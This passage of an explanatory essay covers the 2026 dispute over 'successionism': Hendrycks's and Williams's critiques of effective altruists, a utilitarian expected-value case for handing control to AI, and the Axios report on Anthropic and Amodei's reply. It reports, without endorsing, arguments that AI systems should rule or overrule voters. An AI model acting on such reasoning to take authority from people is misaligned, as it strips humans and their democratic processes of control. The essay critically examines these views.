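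Torres expects Anthropic's stock market listing to bring the movement many billions of dollars. If so, some of the people who fund warnings about AI will be rich because an AI company succeeded, whether or not they identify with the movement.

### The split over successionism

In autumn 2026 the movement came under attack from people who fear AI as much as its members do. The two main articles both appeared in *AI Frontiers*, an online magazine linked to the Center for AI Safety, so they are not entirely independent. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, published the first on 9 September, and Connor Williams published the second in November. Williams considers the movement too close to AI companies and too open to successionism, and he wants "humanists" to take the lead.

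Successionists accept the replacement of humans for two main reasons. Some, whom Hendrycks calls accelerationists, believe that evolution favours greater intelligence and that people shouldn't stand in its way. The computer scientist Rich Sutton, for example, has said that "we should not resist succession". Others are utilitarians who think that AI systems could have far more experiences than humans, and far happier ones. Hendrycks considers the utilitarians more dangerous because they have more influence in AI companies and sound compassionate.

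Hendrycks cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because it will be fitter to survive. These figures are Critch's impressions, not survey results. People may keep such views quiet. Hendrycks mentions an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI who announced that he no longer worked there because of his posts about AI philosophy.

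Hendrycks admits that perhaps none of the effective altruists in AI companies would endorse extinction. But he argues that if the public voted to keep humans in control of AI permanently, a utilitarian might see this as a terrible waste of possible happiness and be tempted to release an AI that could overrule the voters.

A numerical example illustrates his worry. Suppose a future under permanent human control is worth 1 unit and a future full of happy AI systems is worth 1,000. If handing over control has an 80% chance of producing the happy future and a 20% chance of killing everyone and creating nothing of value, its expected value is 800 units. A strict utilitarian would hand over control even if the chance of success were only 1%, because the expected value would be 10 units, still more than the 1 unit from keeping control.

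The result assumes that AI systems can be happy and that humanity must choose now. If humanity can make AI safe first and decide later, a utilitarian loses almost nothing by waiting, for the reason Bostrom gave in 2003. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that utilitarian reasons for delay are weaker than effective altruists suppose. According to the post, the future need not lose its moral value if conscious AI systems replaced humans, so preventing the replacement would not have the overwhelming importance usually claimed for it. The post is evidence that successionist reasoning occurs inside the movement, though it argues against the majority there, who want to delay AI.

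Effective altruists disagreed about whether Hendrycks had been fair. In the discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one rejected his conclusion but thought him much better informed than most critics. Another replied that the movement worries about extinction "almost obsessively". Others argued that an AI with the wrong goals wouldn't pursue anybody's happiness, including its own, so even a successionist needs to solve alignment first.

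They also attacked the alternative Hendrycks prefers, his "Eigenism", which gives more weight to the welfare of those closest to us. According to one participant, the paper setting it out gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

Hendrycks's article argues more convincingly about what utilitarianism implies than about what particular people want. Marriages and shared houses are evidence of influence, but they don't show what someone would do in a crisis. He nonetheless calls utilitarian influence in the industry an "insider threat" and suggests that the government might eventually block it. Five days after the article appeared, Trump dismissed the fear of AI as a hoax, and officials began their attacks on the movement. Nothing suggests that they took their ideas from Hendrycks, but because of his article they could point out that even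 a leading voice on AI risk considered effective altruists dangerous.

This objection concerns what people want to do with AI, so renaming a foundation won't reassure someone who suspects it would welcome humanity's replacement. The foundation could do more by publicly opposing any transfer of power without democratic consent and by supporting laws that would bind its friends in the industry. In May, Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) called for a "new humanism" to defeat the successionists. Humanists would be new messengers, but Williams wants them for their aims rather than their public image.

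### The November dispute over handing decisions to AI

Six days after Williams's article, the argument reached the heads of the largest AI companies. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Dean Ball of OpenAI told her that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that not everyone who held it thought it was good.

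*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who calmly predicted that a benevolent AI would rule over humanity. He said he did not prefer this outcome, but thought it better than everyone dying. Expecting something is different from wanting it, so a critic could accuse him of fatalism but hardly of successionism.

Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei. In February 2026 Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in humans. But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

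Executives at two of Anthropic's competitors presented themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic, but a reputation for wanting to rule the world would hurt its sales, which gives both companies a commercial interest in the contrast.

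Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that a society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished an AI that governs people from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since they were automating the same kinds of work.

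Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with Amodei's reply, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks, although he cited other essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight.

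His distinction deals well with the remark about safety-critical cases, because a car that brakes by itself doesn't govern anyone. It works less well for the economy in his essay. A system that decides how much each person receives has the kind of power that legislatures usually have, even if each payment is a task. He raised this economy only as a possibility, so it doesn't prove that he wants it. He could settle the matter by saying which decisions he would never give to an AI, however well it performed, and who could take back the decisions he did give it.
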